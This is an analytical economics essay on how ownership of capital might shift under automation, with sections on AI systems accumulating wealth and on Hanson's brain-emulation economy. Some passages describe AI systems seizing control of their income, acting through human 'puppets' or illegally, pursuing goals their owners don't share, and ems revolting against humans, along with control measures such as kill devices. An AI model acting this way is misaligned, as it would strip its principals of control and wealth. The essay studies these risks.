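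The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured only about 2.2 per cent of the gains from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI raised output from 100 to 1,000, 2.2 per cent of the gain would be about 20, compared with roughly 130 in Wossnig's baseline. Trammell concludes that profits tend to go to the owners of whatever complements a new technology. Railways, for example, enriched the people who traded goods over them more than the people who built or owned them. He adds that developers still tend to do better than the average firm.

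Like others, I doubt whether railways are a good guide here, because a railway company could not run the farms and shops that used its trains, whereas an AI company might be able to run its customers' businesses. It could keep its best model for that purpose instead of selling access to it. Wossnig's second row is a rough attempt to represent this.

Competition would reduce developers' rents. Rival firms can download open-weight models and offer a similar service for little more than the cost of running them, and in the simulation full competition eliminates the rent. According to Wossnig, Chinese open-weight models led the download charts by early 2026. Developers must also keep spending on research to maintain a lead, because a model is out of date in about eighteen months, so part of what looks like a scarcity rent is a return on that spending.

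Even a durable rent would mostly benefit people who owned the company before others expected the rent. Wossnig values the right to the baseline rent at about 2.2 years of the economy's output. Someone who bought shares at a price reflecting that value would earn only the ordinary return.

### Land, energy and minerals

Robot factories need sites, power and metal. The supply of energy is only partly fixed, since people can build more solar panels and power stations but cannot create more sunny land or oil. An oil well or a mine also runs out as its owner sells what is in it. Land does not wear out, so its owner can spend all the rent every year and still have the same land.

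That gives landowners an advantage even if their share of income never rises. If land received a constant 5 per cent of income while the economy grew a thousandfold, the rent on the average acre would grow a thousandfold too, even if its owner reinvested nothing.

Trammell notes that natural resources now receive around 5 per cent of world income, a much lower share than in the distant past, and that there are few signs of a recovery. He expects the share to approach 100 per cent only near technological maturity, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world, and thinks it may stay low for a long time before that. Land is not yet scarce. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of it.

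How long land's share of income stays low depends on whether technology keeps making each acre more productive. The table shows an invented case in which it doesn't. Land starts with 5 per cent of income, the elasticity of substitution between land and machines is 0.5, and machines at first earn 50 per cent a year, of which 10 percentage points cover wear.

| Machines per acre | Land's share of income | Return on machines after wear |
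|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 40% |
| Twice as many | 10% | 35% |
| 10 times as many | 34% | 14% |
| 26 times as many | 58% | 0% |

In the last row, machines still bring in 42 per cent of income, but replacing worn-out machines uses up all of it. The rest of the income goes to landowners. Keynes's prediction therefore holds for the owners of machines, with land taking the place of the ten tailors.

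If machines multiplied by 18 per cent a year, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations, there would be 26 times as many in about 20 years. Land could therefore become a bottleneck fairly soon if technology stopped economising on it. In the past, technology has kept economising on land. Farmers learned to grow far more on each acre, and the share of income going to natural resources fell even as capital accumulated. This is good evidence that a fixed resource need not become a bottleneck, though it comes from economies that grew much more slowly than an automated one might.

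### When does automation raise scarcity rents?

It seems obvious that if machines make most things cheap, people will spend the savings on whatever is still scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this is true only under a particular condition. The model has machine-made goods, a good in fixed supply such as well-placed sites, and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or turn into machine-made goods. People divide whatever they don't spend on machine-made goods between the other two in constant proportions. It follows that

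total scarcity rent = (*β* ÷ *γ*) × (*M* − *q* × *X*)

where *M* is the total amount of the resource, *q* the price of a machine-made good and *X* the number people buy. The weights *β* and *γ* measure how much people want the fixed good and direct consumption of the resource. Since *M* is constant, the rent rises only if *q* × *X*, the real spending on machine-made goods, falls.

Suppose *M* is worth $100, the two weights are equal, and automation cuts the price of machine-made goods from $1 to 10 cents.

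| | Units bought | Spending on machine-made goods | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | $40 | $60 |
| After, if demand grows modestly | 200 | $20 | $80 |
| After, if demand grows tenfold | 400 | $40 | $60 |
| After, if demand grows even more | 700 | $70 | $30 |

The price falls by the same amount in all three later cases, but owners of the fixed good gain in one, break even in another and lose half their income in the third. If everyone is alike, the outcome depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. The rent rises if each doubling of consumption reduces the value of an extra unit by more than half, and falls if the reduction is smaller. A similar threshold determines whether spending moves from machines to human services, so owners of scarce sites and sellers of human company would both gain if people tired of machine-made goods quickly.

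In Song's model, people enjoy the fixed good directly, and machine-made goods require no land. If factories also needed sites, the boom in demand in the last row would raise industrial land rents. The result therefore applies better to desirable locations than to land used in production.

Song also shows that a fixed supply of computing hardware can stop earning rent. In one simulation, demand for the output is fixed and each chip becomes more and more productive. The total rent on the chips falls from 64 to practically zero, in an economy with resources of 1,000. In another, the computers can produce only a limited amount and customers always want more than that. The rent then rises from 446 to 607.

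Governments could create either kind of scarcity. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to cap the total production of robots and compute, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Song's reasoning implies that the permits would stay valuable only while people wanted more than the permitted machines could produce. If better software let a capped number of chips satisfy everyone, the dividend would shrink towards zero, though the output would then be very cheap.

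## Models of saving: could AI systems come to own most of the capital?

Two sisters each inherit $100,000 of the same shares, which return 10 per cent a year. One spends half of her return and the other spends a tenth, and both reinvest the rest. After 50 years the first sister has $1.15 million and the second has $7.4 million. The first sister has got richer every year, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. If AI systems could own capital too and spent less of what it earned than people did, humanity's share of wealth could fall in the same way, even if people started with all the right assets.

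### The most patient owner

The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured at the end of a 1928 paper on saving that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), for an economy in which households earn wages, live for ever and cannot borrow. Each household needs a minimum return to maintain its wealth, say 3 per cent for the most patient household and 5 per cent for the rest. Saving pushes the return down, because each extra machine adds less to output when the number of workers is fixed. Below 5 per cent, the other households start spending their capital while the patient one keeps accumulating. The economy can come to rest only at a return of 3 per cent, with the patient household owning all the capital and everyone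 else living on wages.

Becker identified the steady state but did not show that the economy reaches it. In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that it does, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. Their proof assumes that households adjust their saving continuously. If households decide only once per period, wealth can cycle or move chaotically forever, and in one example even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Patience clearly gives an owner an advantage, but whether the most patient household ends up owning everything depends on mathematical details that no real economy would match.

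Becker's impatient households can fall back on their wages, which full automation might make negligible. But if robots can build robots, the return on capital need not fall as capital accumulates. As long as it stays above 5 per cent, even the impatient households keep getting richer, although their share of the capital shrinks towards zero.

### Humans and AI systems with the same return

Suppose that humans and AI systems both earn a return *r*. Each year humans consume a fraction *c*ₕ of their wealth and AI systems a fraction *c*ₐ. Human wealth then grows at the rate *r* − *c*ₕ and AI wealth at *r* − *c*ₐ. If *s* is the human share of all wealth,

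yearly percentage change in *s* = −(1 − *s*) × (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ)

The return cancels out because it raises both fortunes at the same rate. The table is based on an assumed return of 10 per cent, with humans consuming 5 per cent of their wealth and AI systems 1 per cent of theirs, all compounded continuously.

| Year | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | the same |
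| 50 | 93% | 12 times |
| 115 | 50% | about 310 times |
| 150 | 20% | about 1,800 times |
| 230 | 1% | nearly 100,000 times |

The factor (1 − *s*) makes the decline slow at first. People's share falls by 6 percentage points in the first 50 years and by 43 in the next 65, so the early figures would look reassuring.

A smaller AI stake at the start only delays the outcome. If AI systems began with a millionth of all wealth instead of a hundredth, they would need about 345 years to reach half. They would get there sooner with a higher return, if people kept spending half of their income and AI systems a tenth, as in the table. At a return of 40 per cent, AI systems would own half after 29 years, and people would again be about 310 times richer by then.

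How far the human share of capital falls depends heavily on the assumption that human spending grows in step with human wealth for ever. If people instead stopped raising their consumption once they were 100 times as rich as in year 0, they would save a growing fraction of their income, and from about year 114 they would consume a smaller fraction of their wealth than the AI systems did. Their share would bottom out at about 63 per cent and start to recover. Trammell notes that the rich have historically saved more than the poor, which makes some shift towards saving plausible.

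Some people also save more than others. Suppose ordinary people start with 98 per cent of all wealth, AI systems with 1 per cent, and human foundations that spend as little as the AI systems with the remaining 1 per cent. The human share would never fall below 50 per cent, but nearly all of it would eventually belong to the foundations. American law typically requires foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, the same rate as ordinary people in the example, though Trammell thinks foundations can largely get around this rule. He also suggests that governments could impose a minimum spending rate on individuals, to stop the wealth of the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else's. A similar rule for AI owners would close the gap in the formula, unless they passed off investment as spending.

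AI systems might not save more than humans do. An AI that valued running many copies of itself might spend heavily on computing. But Ramsey's logic also applies among AI systems. If some saved more than others, the thriftiest would end up with most of the AI-owned wealth, so the average AI's saving habits would matter less and less.

### Risk and the Kelly rule

Owners who save equally can still end up with different amounts of wealth if they take different risks. For example, an investor might be offered a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. They can repeat it as often as they like, and each time they choose what fraction of their wealth to stake.

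| Fraction staked each round | Average gain per round | Typical result of 200 rounds, starting with $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | about $2,000 |
| 20% | 4% | about $5,600 |
| 40% | 8% | about $61 |
| 100% | 20% | nothing |

The Kelly rule picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet like this one, that stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is 20 per cent. Larger stakes have a higher average gain, but that average comes from a few very lucky investors. A 40 per cent loss followed by a 40 per cent gain leaves an investor 16 per cent down.

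According to Trammell, if everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, owners who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth, are practically certain to end up owning almost everything. His list of eventual owners therefore includes people who start out richest, save most, follow the Kelly rule most closely, and bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. He adds that AI systems may be able to commit to a policy much more easily than humans can.

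Rentiers would have good reason to be more cautious than the rule recommends. In the example, an investor who follows it has a 40 to 50 per cent chance of seeing their fortune fall to half its original size or less at some point, which is frightening for someone with no wages to fall back on. But caution may reduce their share of capital only slowly. If each round lasts a year, and humans stake 10 per cent while equally thrifty AI systems stake 20, the human share takes about 900 years to fall from 99 to 50 per cent, whereas the difference in spending produced the same fall in 115 years.

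### Newcomers who start with nothing

In the saving model, AI systems that start with no wealth never get any. Beren's argument against the rentier picture does not have this limitation, because he expects AI systems to build up capital from value that human owners fail to capture.

Suppose an AI agent rents a human-owned data centre for $100 a day and earns $130 a day with it. The owner would like to charge $130 but doesn't know what the computing is worth to the agent, so the agent keeps $30 a day and can eventually buy equipment of its own. Beren points out that even if humans held a monopoly on capital, they could prevent this only by charging every user the most that user would pay. He thinks feudal landlords came close, because a field's yield varied little from year to year and depended more on the soil than on the tenant. But a landlord who knew what land was worth for growing wheat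 could not tell what it was worth to someone planning a steel mill.

Industrialisation also changed what counted as capital. Nearly all capital had been land, but then factories, railways and canals earned far higher returns. Beren expects AI to create new kinds of capital, perhaps including ownership of AI minds, so owning everything valuable today would not guarantee owning what is valuable later.

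Investors who can't predict the winners are usually advised to buy an index fund, which holds a small piece of every company on a list. Beren replies that no such fund covers the whole economy, because index funds hold established firms, while most of the growth in a technological upheaval comes from new ones. Some new firms also grow so fast from so little money that their founders never have to sell much of the company. According to Trammell, private firms hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, and an index of public shares leaves them out. Ordinary savers can still invest in most of that capital, although the private firms may well include the fastest-growing ones.

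### How large would the leak have to be?

Let λ be the fraction of each year's gains on human capital that leaks to AI systems. Human capital then grows at (1 − λ) times the rate of the total. When total capital has grown *K*-fold, human capital has grown *K*^(1−λ)-fold, so if humans owned everything at the start,

human share = *K*^(−λ)

| Fraction of gains that leaks | Human share after 1,000-fold growth | Human wealth by then | Human share after million-fold growth |
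|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933 times | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 501 times | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 32 times | 0.1% |

Beren argues that compounding makes the loss of control almost inevitable. He writes that if incumbents lose even 1 per cent of the value to newcomers in each round, their share shrinks geometrically and is almost completely diluted within a few "economic generations". The formula doesn't support this for a leak of 1 per cent, because total capital would have to grow about 10³⁰-fold before the human share fell to half. With a leak of 50 per cent, it would only have to quadruple. The argument therefore depends on the size of the leak.

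Beren guesses that incumbents now capture less than half of the value that growth creates. If AI systems took over the newcomers' role, the guess would put λ above 50 per cent. But today's newcomers are human founders and employees, who can legally keep what they earn, so their gains leave the human share unchanged.

A small leak could still matter because it would give AI systems something to save. A leak of 1 per cent over a thousandfold expansion would leave them with nearly 7 per cent of all wealth. Even if the leak then stopped, the difference in spending from the earlier example would raise their share to half in about another 66 years.

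### The landed aristocrats

In Beren's comparison, the landed aristocracy controlled the political system and most of the capital when industrialisation began. No group was better placed to finance factories and railways. Within 100 to 200 years, aristocrats had become minor players at best, and in many countries they lost their position peacefully.

Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that people remember the families who survived and forget those who lost everything to conquest, land reform or revolution. They also thought Britain a misleading example, because it had only 322 English and Scottish peers in 1707, whereas nobles made up roughly 2 per cent of Europe's population during that century. Figures on what became of a typical noble family would settle much of the dispute, but nobody involved had any.

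The comparison with the aristocrats shows that owning most of an economy's capital does not ensure owning most of it a century later. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI systems today, unlike the industrialists, cannot own the factories they build. Beren thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than to have been a powerful lord several hundred years ago, and that humanity's decline could be similarly comfortable. He thinks the decline would take decades or centuries, and that human political power would outlast human economic power.

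### Two economies side by side

Growiec and colleagues also describe a future in which the human share of capital tends to zero. They call it a "dual human–TAI economy", with TAI meaning transformative AI that does every valuable task better than people. It begins when AI systems gain control of the income from their own services. Managers might grant them that control under competitive pressure, or the systems might seize it. They could then hold it through legal personhood, through authority to act for a company, through human "puppets", or in plain violation of the law. If they respected human property, both sides would keep accumulating machines and buildings, but the human share would shrink toward zero.

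The paper deliberately leaves saving behaviour open and does not derive this outcome from it. It describes humans running a slow-growing economy, using human work and perhaps some AI tools, alongside a booming economy that increasingly supplies itself. But people who owned chips and robots could presumably lease them to the booming economy and earn the return available there. In that case, their share would fall only if they spent more than the AI systems, invested worse or lost value through a leak.

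The paper's prediction that income will shift from software to hardware also makes it harder for the AI systems to come to own most of the capital. If they controlled only the income from software, they would have to buy hardware early, before software's share of income shrank.

For a country's residents, losing income to autonomous AI is arithmetically the same as losing it to foreign owners. Wossnig's simulation, in which foreigners use their AI profits to buy up the country's other capital, is therefore also a rough model of AI ownership. Growiec and colleagues add that inequality among humans might decline in the dual economy, and that humans and machines could come into conflict over land, energy and minerals. Korinek has modelled this kind of competition elsewhere.

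### AI systems that save for someone else

All these routes require AI systems to own wealth, or to control it as an owner would. If a woman owns a company whose AI managers reinvest 90 per cent of the profit, the reinvestment makes her richer. In the saving formula, it lowers *c*ₕ, the fraction that humans consume, and so protects the human share. An owner who worried that she or her grandchildren would spend too much could use AI managers to enforce a saving plan.

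Trammell's account of entrepreneurs, in effect a reply to Beren, is that new fortunes have kept displacing old ones partly because investors could not own the founders. Once the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", that source of turnover disappears. One of Beren's readers made a similar point, that the Industrial Revolution would not have displaced the aristocrats if they had held most of the capital and a matching fraction of industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to enriching them. This reply holds only if AI systems really do serve their owners, which is far from certain, since shareholders already have only weak control over human managers.

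### What the law allowed in 2026

An AI system that cannot own anything cannot legally keep the $30 that a landlord fails to collect. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that at least four American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). Ordinary company law is also an obstacle, since Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

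Delaware may add an exception by creating a new kind of firm, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, as part of a test that regulators supervise. It would be one of the first formal legal frameworks for commerce by AI agents, according to *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). On 26 October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) raised an open question about its transparency.

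An AIC need not reduce the human share. Hoel and Aguirre liken it to a single-member limited liability company, which its member owns. If the member has to be a person, or a firm that people own, the profits still belong to humans. Hoel and Aguirre still oppose the idea because they expect almost any right for AI systems to lead to further rights until humans lose power. They want the law to require that natural persons control AI systems.

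Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a similar entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, for a different reason. When thousands of short-lived AI agents copy themselves and work together, a court may be unable to tell which of them caused some harm. An A-corp would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and every action would carry a digital certificate that investigators could trace. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would run it. These systems would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the threat of losing them in a lawsuit should make the systems careful. Arbel and colleagues regard this as a modest step from statutes in Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise organisations governed partly through software.

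That threat works only if there is something to lose. A paper by Claudio Zucca, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Owners could therefore spread a business over many entities with hardly any assets in each. Many of them would also run on the same AI model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

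Humans would own every A-corp, but Arbel and colleagues mention in a footnote how value could leak to the AI systems that manage one. These managers may have goals that the owner doesn't share. The owner could take out all the money and close the firm, but if it was doing well, the owner might earn more by offering the AI systems a "salary", meaning permission to use some of the firm's assets for their own goals. That salary is a leak in Beren's sense, even though the AI systems have no property rights. Arbel and colleagues answer the broader worry about human disempowerment by noting that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that human voters could restrict the size of A-corps or keep them out of critical sectors.

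Some writers want AI systems to have property rights. Salib and Goldstein had argued for this in earlier papers, reasoning that AI systems able to earn and own things would have more to gain from trade than from attacking people. Barnett argues that a growing population of AI agents with rights would make existing people richer in absolute terms, through innovation, larger markets and gains from trade, while reducing their relative control. By the leakage formula, if AI property rights caused 10 per cent of the gains to leak, capital would have to grow about 2,150-fold for people to end up as rich as they would after 1,000-fold growth without the leak. They would then own 46 per cent of the capital instead of all of it.

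Beren draws the opposite conclusion and wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. He thinks this is feasible because firms have little economic reason to build such agents when obedient ones are more useful. But the Delaware proposal suggests at least some demand for agents that run a business largely by themselves. A law against AI personhood would not stop all of them from accumulating wealth. A charitable foundation owns its assets and has no owner, and an AI system could manage one under instructions to reinvest nearly everything. Whether that fortune still counted as human wealth would depend on who could change the instructions.

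## A worked-out scenario: biological humans as investors in an economy of brain emulations

Models of saving include little detail about where the human owners would live or how much time they would have to adjust. Hanson worked out these details in his book *The Age of Em*, which he summarised in an essay, *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016). The workers in this scenario are brain emulations, or ems. To make one, engineers scan a particular person's brain, record its cells and connections, and build a computer model that responds as the original would. A good em remembers the person's past and can do the person's job.

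Hanson expected ems within about a century, and thought ordinary software would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. Ordinary AI has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, so this order now looks wrong. But nobody else has described in comparable detail what happens to human investors in such a transition. *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026) presented the scenario again a decade later.

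### From one worker to trillions

Alexander (2016) explains in *Book Review* that a company with a thousand vacancies for programmers could hire one excellent em and copy her a thousand times. Suppose she can earn $400 a day and the computer that runs her rents for $20. Each extra copy then brings in $380 a day after rent, so someone makes more copies. The copies compete with each other for work and for computers, which pushes wages down and rents up. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage barely covers the rent, which is the subsistence level for an em. Hanson expects trillions of ems, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people and typically running about a thousand times as fast as a human brain.

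Human wages fall along with em wages, because an em's upkeep soon costs less than a person's food and housing. The cost of computing also sets the wage in Restrepo's model. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that when machines are very different from people, each does some jobs better than the other. But ems are so similar to people that if they were much better at some jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all. Humans could then earn wages mainly by serving other humans.

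Because labour is this cheap to copy, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and friend of Hanson's, attacks the two arguments for this figure on Econlib. One concerns a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The other argument extrapolates from the large jumps in growth when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

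Caplan replies that zoning rules alone could prevent such growth, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that one could have ruled out the earlier jumps in the same way. That is a fair reply to the claim that such a jump is impossible, but two earlier jumps are very little data for predicting the size of a third. Hanson is slightly more cautious in a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where he expects a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

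### What the humans own and where they live

Biological humans own all the capital in the economy of brain emulations (ems), including its land, shares, bonds and patents. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman (2008) explains how investors could profit from ems who live at subsistence. Such ems can't pay for their own training, so an investor pays to train one em and collects from its copies. If the training costs $50,000 and each of 10,000 copies repays $6, the investor makes $10,000. Other investors rent out the computers that ems run on.

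Hanson expects asset values to double about as fast as the economy. But in a passage of the book that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions* (Bet On It), he says humans would gradually fall behind. They would choose worse investments than ems, spend more of the income, and pay less attention. The inattention is hard to avoid, since an em at the typical speed experiences 83 years between monthly account statements. The table shows the result if humans own everything at the start and their wealth doubles nine times while the economy doubles ten times.

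| Months | Size of the economy | Human wealth | Human share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 64 times | 42 times | 66% |
| 12 | 4,096 times | about 1,800 times | 44% |
| 24 | 17 million times | 3.2 million times | 19% |

The human share falls as it did in the saving models, but over two years instead of decades. Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two, and he does not claim to know what comes next.

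The ems live in a few cities densely packed with hot computers, partly to reduce signal delays. A message travelling 6,000 kilometres at the speed of light takes a fiftieth of a second, which feels like 20 seconds to an em running at the typical speed. Humans keep most of the rest of the Earth. In Hanson's account, ems could easily afford to buy it but want little from it beyond energy, raw materials and cooling.

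This probably would not last. One reader of Hanson's blog calculated that an industry doubling every month could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years, and inferred that ems would cover most of the Earth as well. Hanson told Klein only that ems would leave the land to humans "at least for a while". If humans still owned the land when ems wanted it, the owners might sell at a very high price, but they would then have to live somewhere else.

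### People who own nothing

People without assets, charity, government transfers or the ability to steal would probably starve, according to the book. Very little wealth would be enough to save them. At the human rate of growth in the table, $100 of shares would grow to about $178,000 in a year, but to only $187 in the first month, so someone with no other resources would need help early on.

Hanson therefore recommends making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance. Once ems appeared, the change could take only five years, so he advises against waiting for clear signs. He adds that redistribution among humans would do unusually little economic harm, because income taxes can discourage people from working, and these humans would already be retired.

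In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a bleaker possibility, in which most humans would be "idle rentiers" who barely get by on savings or state subsidies and can't afford the anti-ageing medicine that others have. *Superintelligence 18* quotes this description and replies that people with some capital should do quite well unless others steal it or manoeuvre it away from them. Given Hanson's growth rates, that seems right for people who own part of the growing economy. Someone with a fixed pension could still end up as Bostrom describes if food or housing prices rose.

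### Caplan's first answer: humans would be in charge

Caplan argues that Hanson is in effect predicting a wonderful life for humans, even though Hanson writes that robots would dominate the world and sideline ordinary people. Caplan finds this a strange way to describe people who would own nearly everything, and asks in Bet On It's *The Age of Em* whether anyone should pity General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling the cars themselves.

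Caplan goes further than Hanson and expects humans to keep all the wealth, however badly they invest, because humans would own the ems and the ems would own nothing. Part of this disagreement is about whether to count an em's wages as income. Suppose an em adds $100 a day to a firm's sales, earns $90 and spends all of it on renting the computer that runs it. Humans own both the firm and the computer, so they receive $10 in profit and $90 in rent. If the em counts as a person, total income is $190 and the human share is 53 per cent. If the em counts as equipment, the $90 is a running cost, total income is $100 and the human share is 100 per cent. Humans receive $100 either way. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan says that a robot without mental states no more consumes its wages than his toaster eats bread.

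The disagreement about who accumulates capital is also about what ems would be like and how humans would treat them. Caplan (2016) thinks a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. Most people would not see them as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would also choose which brains to copy, and he expects them to choose humble workaholics who are content to serve.

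At Caplan's suggestion, Hanson read the literature on the economics of slavery, and he reports in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he found no support for the prediction in it. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he writes that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He also doubts that threats of pain motivate anyone to do creative work. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly.

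Neither side has much evidence about whom firms would copy. Hanson's observation about productive people is weaker than it looks, because firms would need only a few hundred originals out of billions of people and could search for the rare ones who were both brilliant and submissive. But legal ownership would not make an em docile, so if the selection failed, humans would own trillions of fast, capable and resentful minds.

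### Caplan's second answer: humans would be in grave danger

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan argues that if ems are psychologically like people, they will probably do terrible things to the first humans who meet them. The ems would vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to production. The ems would also develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations.

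The speed of ems makes even a small risk dangerous. Suppose the chance that ems turn on humans is 0.1 per cent in each year that ems experience. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 such years, and humans have to survive all of them:

risk per calendar year = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

In his example, Caplan assumes a 0.5 per cent risk per em generation and arrives at about 40 per cent per calendar year, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. If a generation lasted 25 subjective years and ems ran at 1,000 times human speed, there would be only 40 generations a year, and the annual risk would be 18 per cent.

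| Risk per year of em experience | Risk within one calendar year | Risk within two calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 2% |

For a human to have a 90 per cent chance of 50 years of retirement, the risk per em year would have to be below about 1 in 475,000. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that such stability is possible.

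The calculation assumes that every em year carries the same independent risk, which probably exaggerates the danger. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that em society is permanently peaceful, and a 50 per cent chance that it carries a risk of 0.2 per cent per em year. The average risk in the first em year is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk over a calendar year is 43 per cent instead of 63, and the cumulative risk never exceeds 50 per cent, however many years pass. It is also uncertain how much of the danger depends on em time rather than calendar time. Plots and grudges develop at the speed of em thought, but weapons factories take calendar time to build. Even if only a tenth of the danger depended on em time, the risk would be about 10 per cent a year, which is far too high for a secure retirement.

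### Hanson's answer on stability

Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan pressed him to say whether the argument was wrong and why. After a public debate that October, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year at 30 per cent. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

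An annual risk of 30 per cent corresponds to about 0.036 per cent per em year, compared with 0.051 per cent for Caplan's 40 per cent. The upper end of Hanson's range is therefore close to Caplan's estimate, although one of them describes the scenario as hopeful and the other as a catastrophe. (Caplan thinks ems would in fact be docile, so his 40 per cent applies only to Hanson's version of them.)

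Hanson bases his hope partly on the safety of today's retirees and on ems sharing a legal system with humans. He also expects humans to have allies among retired ems. After a career of a century or two, an em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and the em retires to a life of leisure at a slower speed. In Alexander's example, an em that costs $100 a year to run at full speed costs 10 cents a year at a thousandth of that speed, so it could live indefinitely on a 1 per cent return from $10 in savings.

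A retired em is a rentier too, and a war or revolution would threaten it just as it threatens humans. Working ems would also have a reason to protect retirees, because many of the ems in power at any moment would soon retire themselves. At 1,000 times human speed, a career of a century or two lasts only five to ten weeks of calendar time.

These allies would be weak. In the time a retired em running at a thousandth of human speed experienced one day, a typical em worker would experience about 2,700 years. A retiree could hardly follow a political crisis, let alone intervene in one. Hanson also expects em democracies to weight votes by speed, which would give the slowest citizens almost no influence. The retirees might have money to hire faster ems as lawyers or guards, but humans could do the same, and both groups would then depend on the loyalty of the ems they hired.

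### Evicting the Alices

Many ems might never reach retirement. Shulman raised this problem in 2008, responding to an early version of Hanson's scenario. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on a company's servers and specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another em, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their computers, so the company is entitled to switch them off. Shulman asks whether millions of closely related people would accept this peacefully or would use politics and violence to take capital from its owners. Other ems who expected the same fate might join them.

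He concludes that capital owners would probably lose their property unless they could reliably make ems obey, even when obeying meant dying. But a government or company that could make whole populations of ems accept their deaths could use the same control to take over the world.

Hanson answered that many poor societies have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of elderly people without revolt, and that most of them were not totalitarian. He listed practical precautions. Lenders could, for example, fit an em's hardware with a device to disable it, or test an em in simulated revolts before copying it. They could introduce better versions slowly, so that few ems became obsolete at once. The owner who switches the Alices off could be another copy of Alice. Shulman agreed that methods like these might work, but thought they confirmed that the scenario requires powerful control.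 Hanson thought that repossessing hardware and checking a worker's record were too ordinary to produce a world dictatorship.

The most humane precaution against revolt is to promise every em retirement at a slow running speed if it stops work peacefully. On Alexander's figures, running a million retired copies of one em at a thousandth of human speed would take only as much computing as running a thousand at full human speed. But Hanson points out that societies able to avoid both such promises and frequent revolts would have a competitive advantage. The competition that lowers em wages would therefore also press societies to cut back on retirement.

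Shulman (2010) later proposed in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition might produce ems who accept deletion. A firm could save an em when it was most rested, run a copy for an hour and delete the copy before it got tired. Ems who cared more about the group than about themselves would consent, and could be several times as productive at short tasks as ems who resisted. Eventually, most ems might belong to "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

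Hanson responds in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits of coordination. An em could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay, which would require much less than complete devotion to a group. He also argues that keeping the values of many copies identical would be costly, because their values diverge as they adapt to different jobs.

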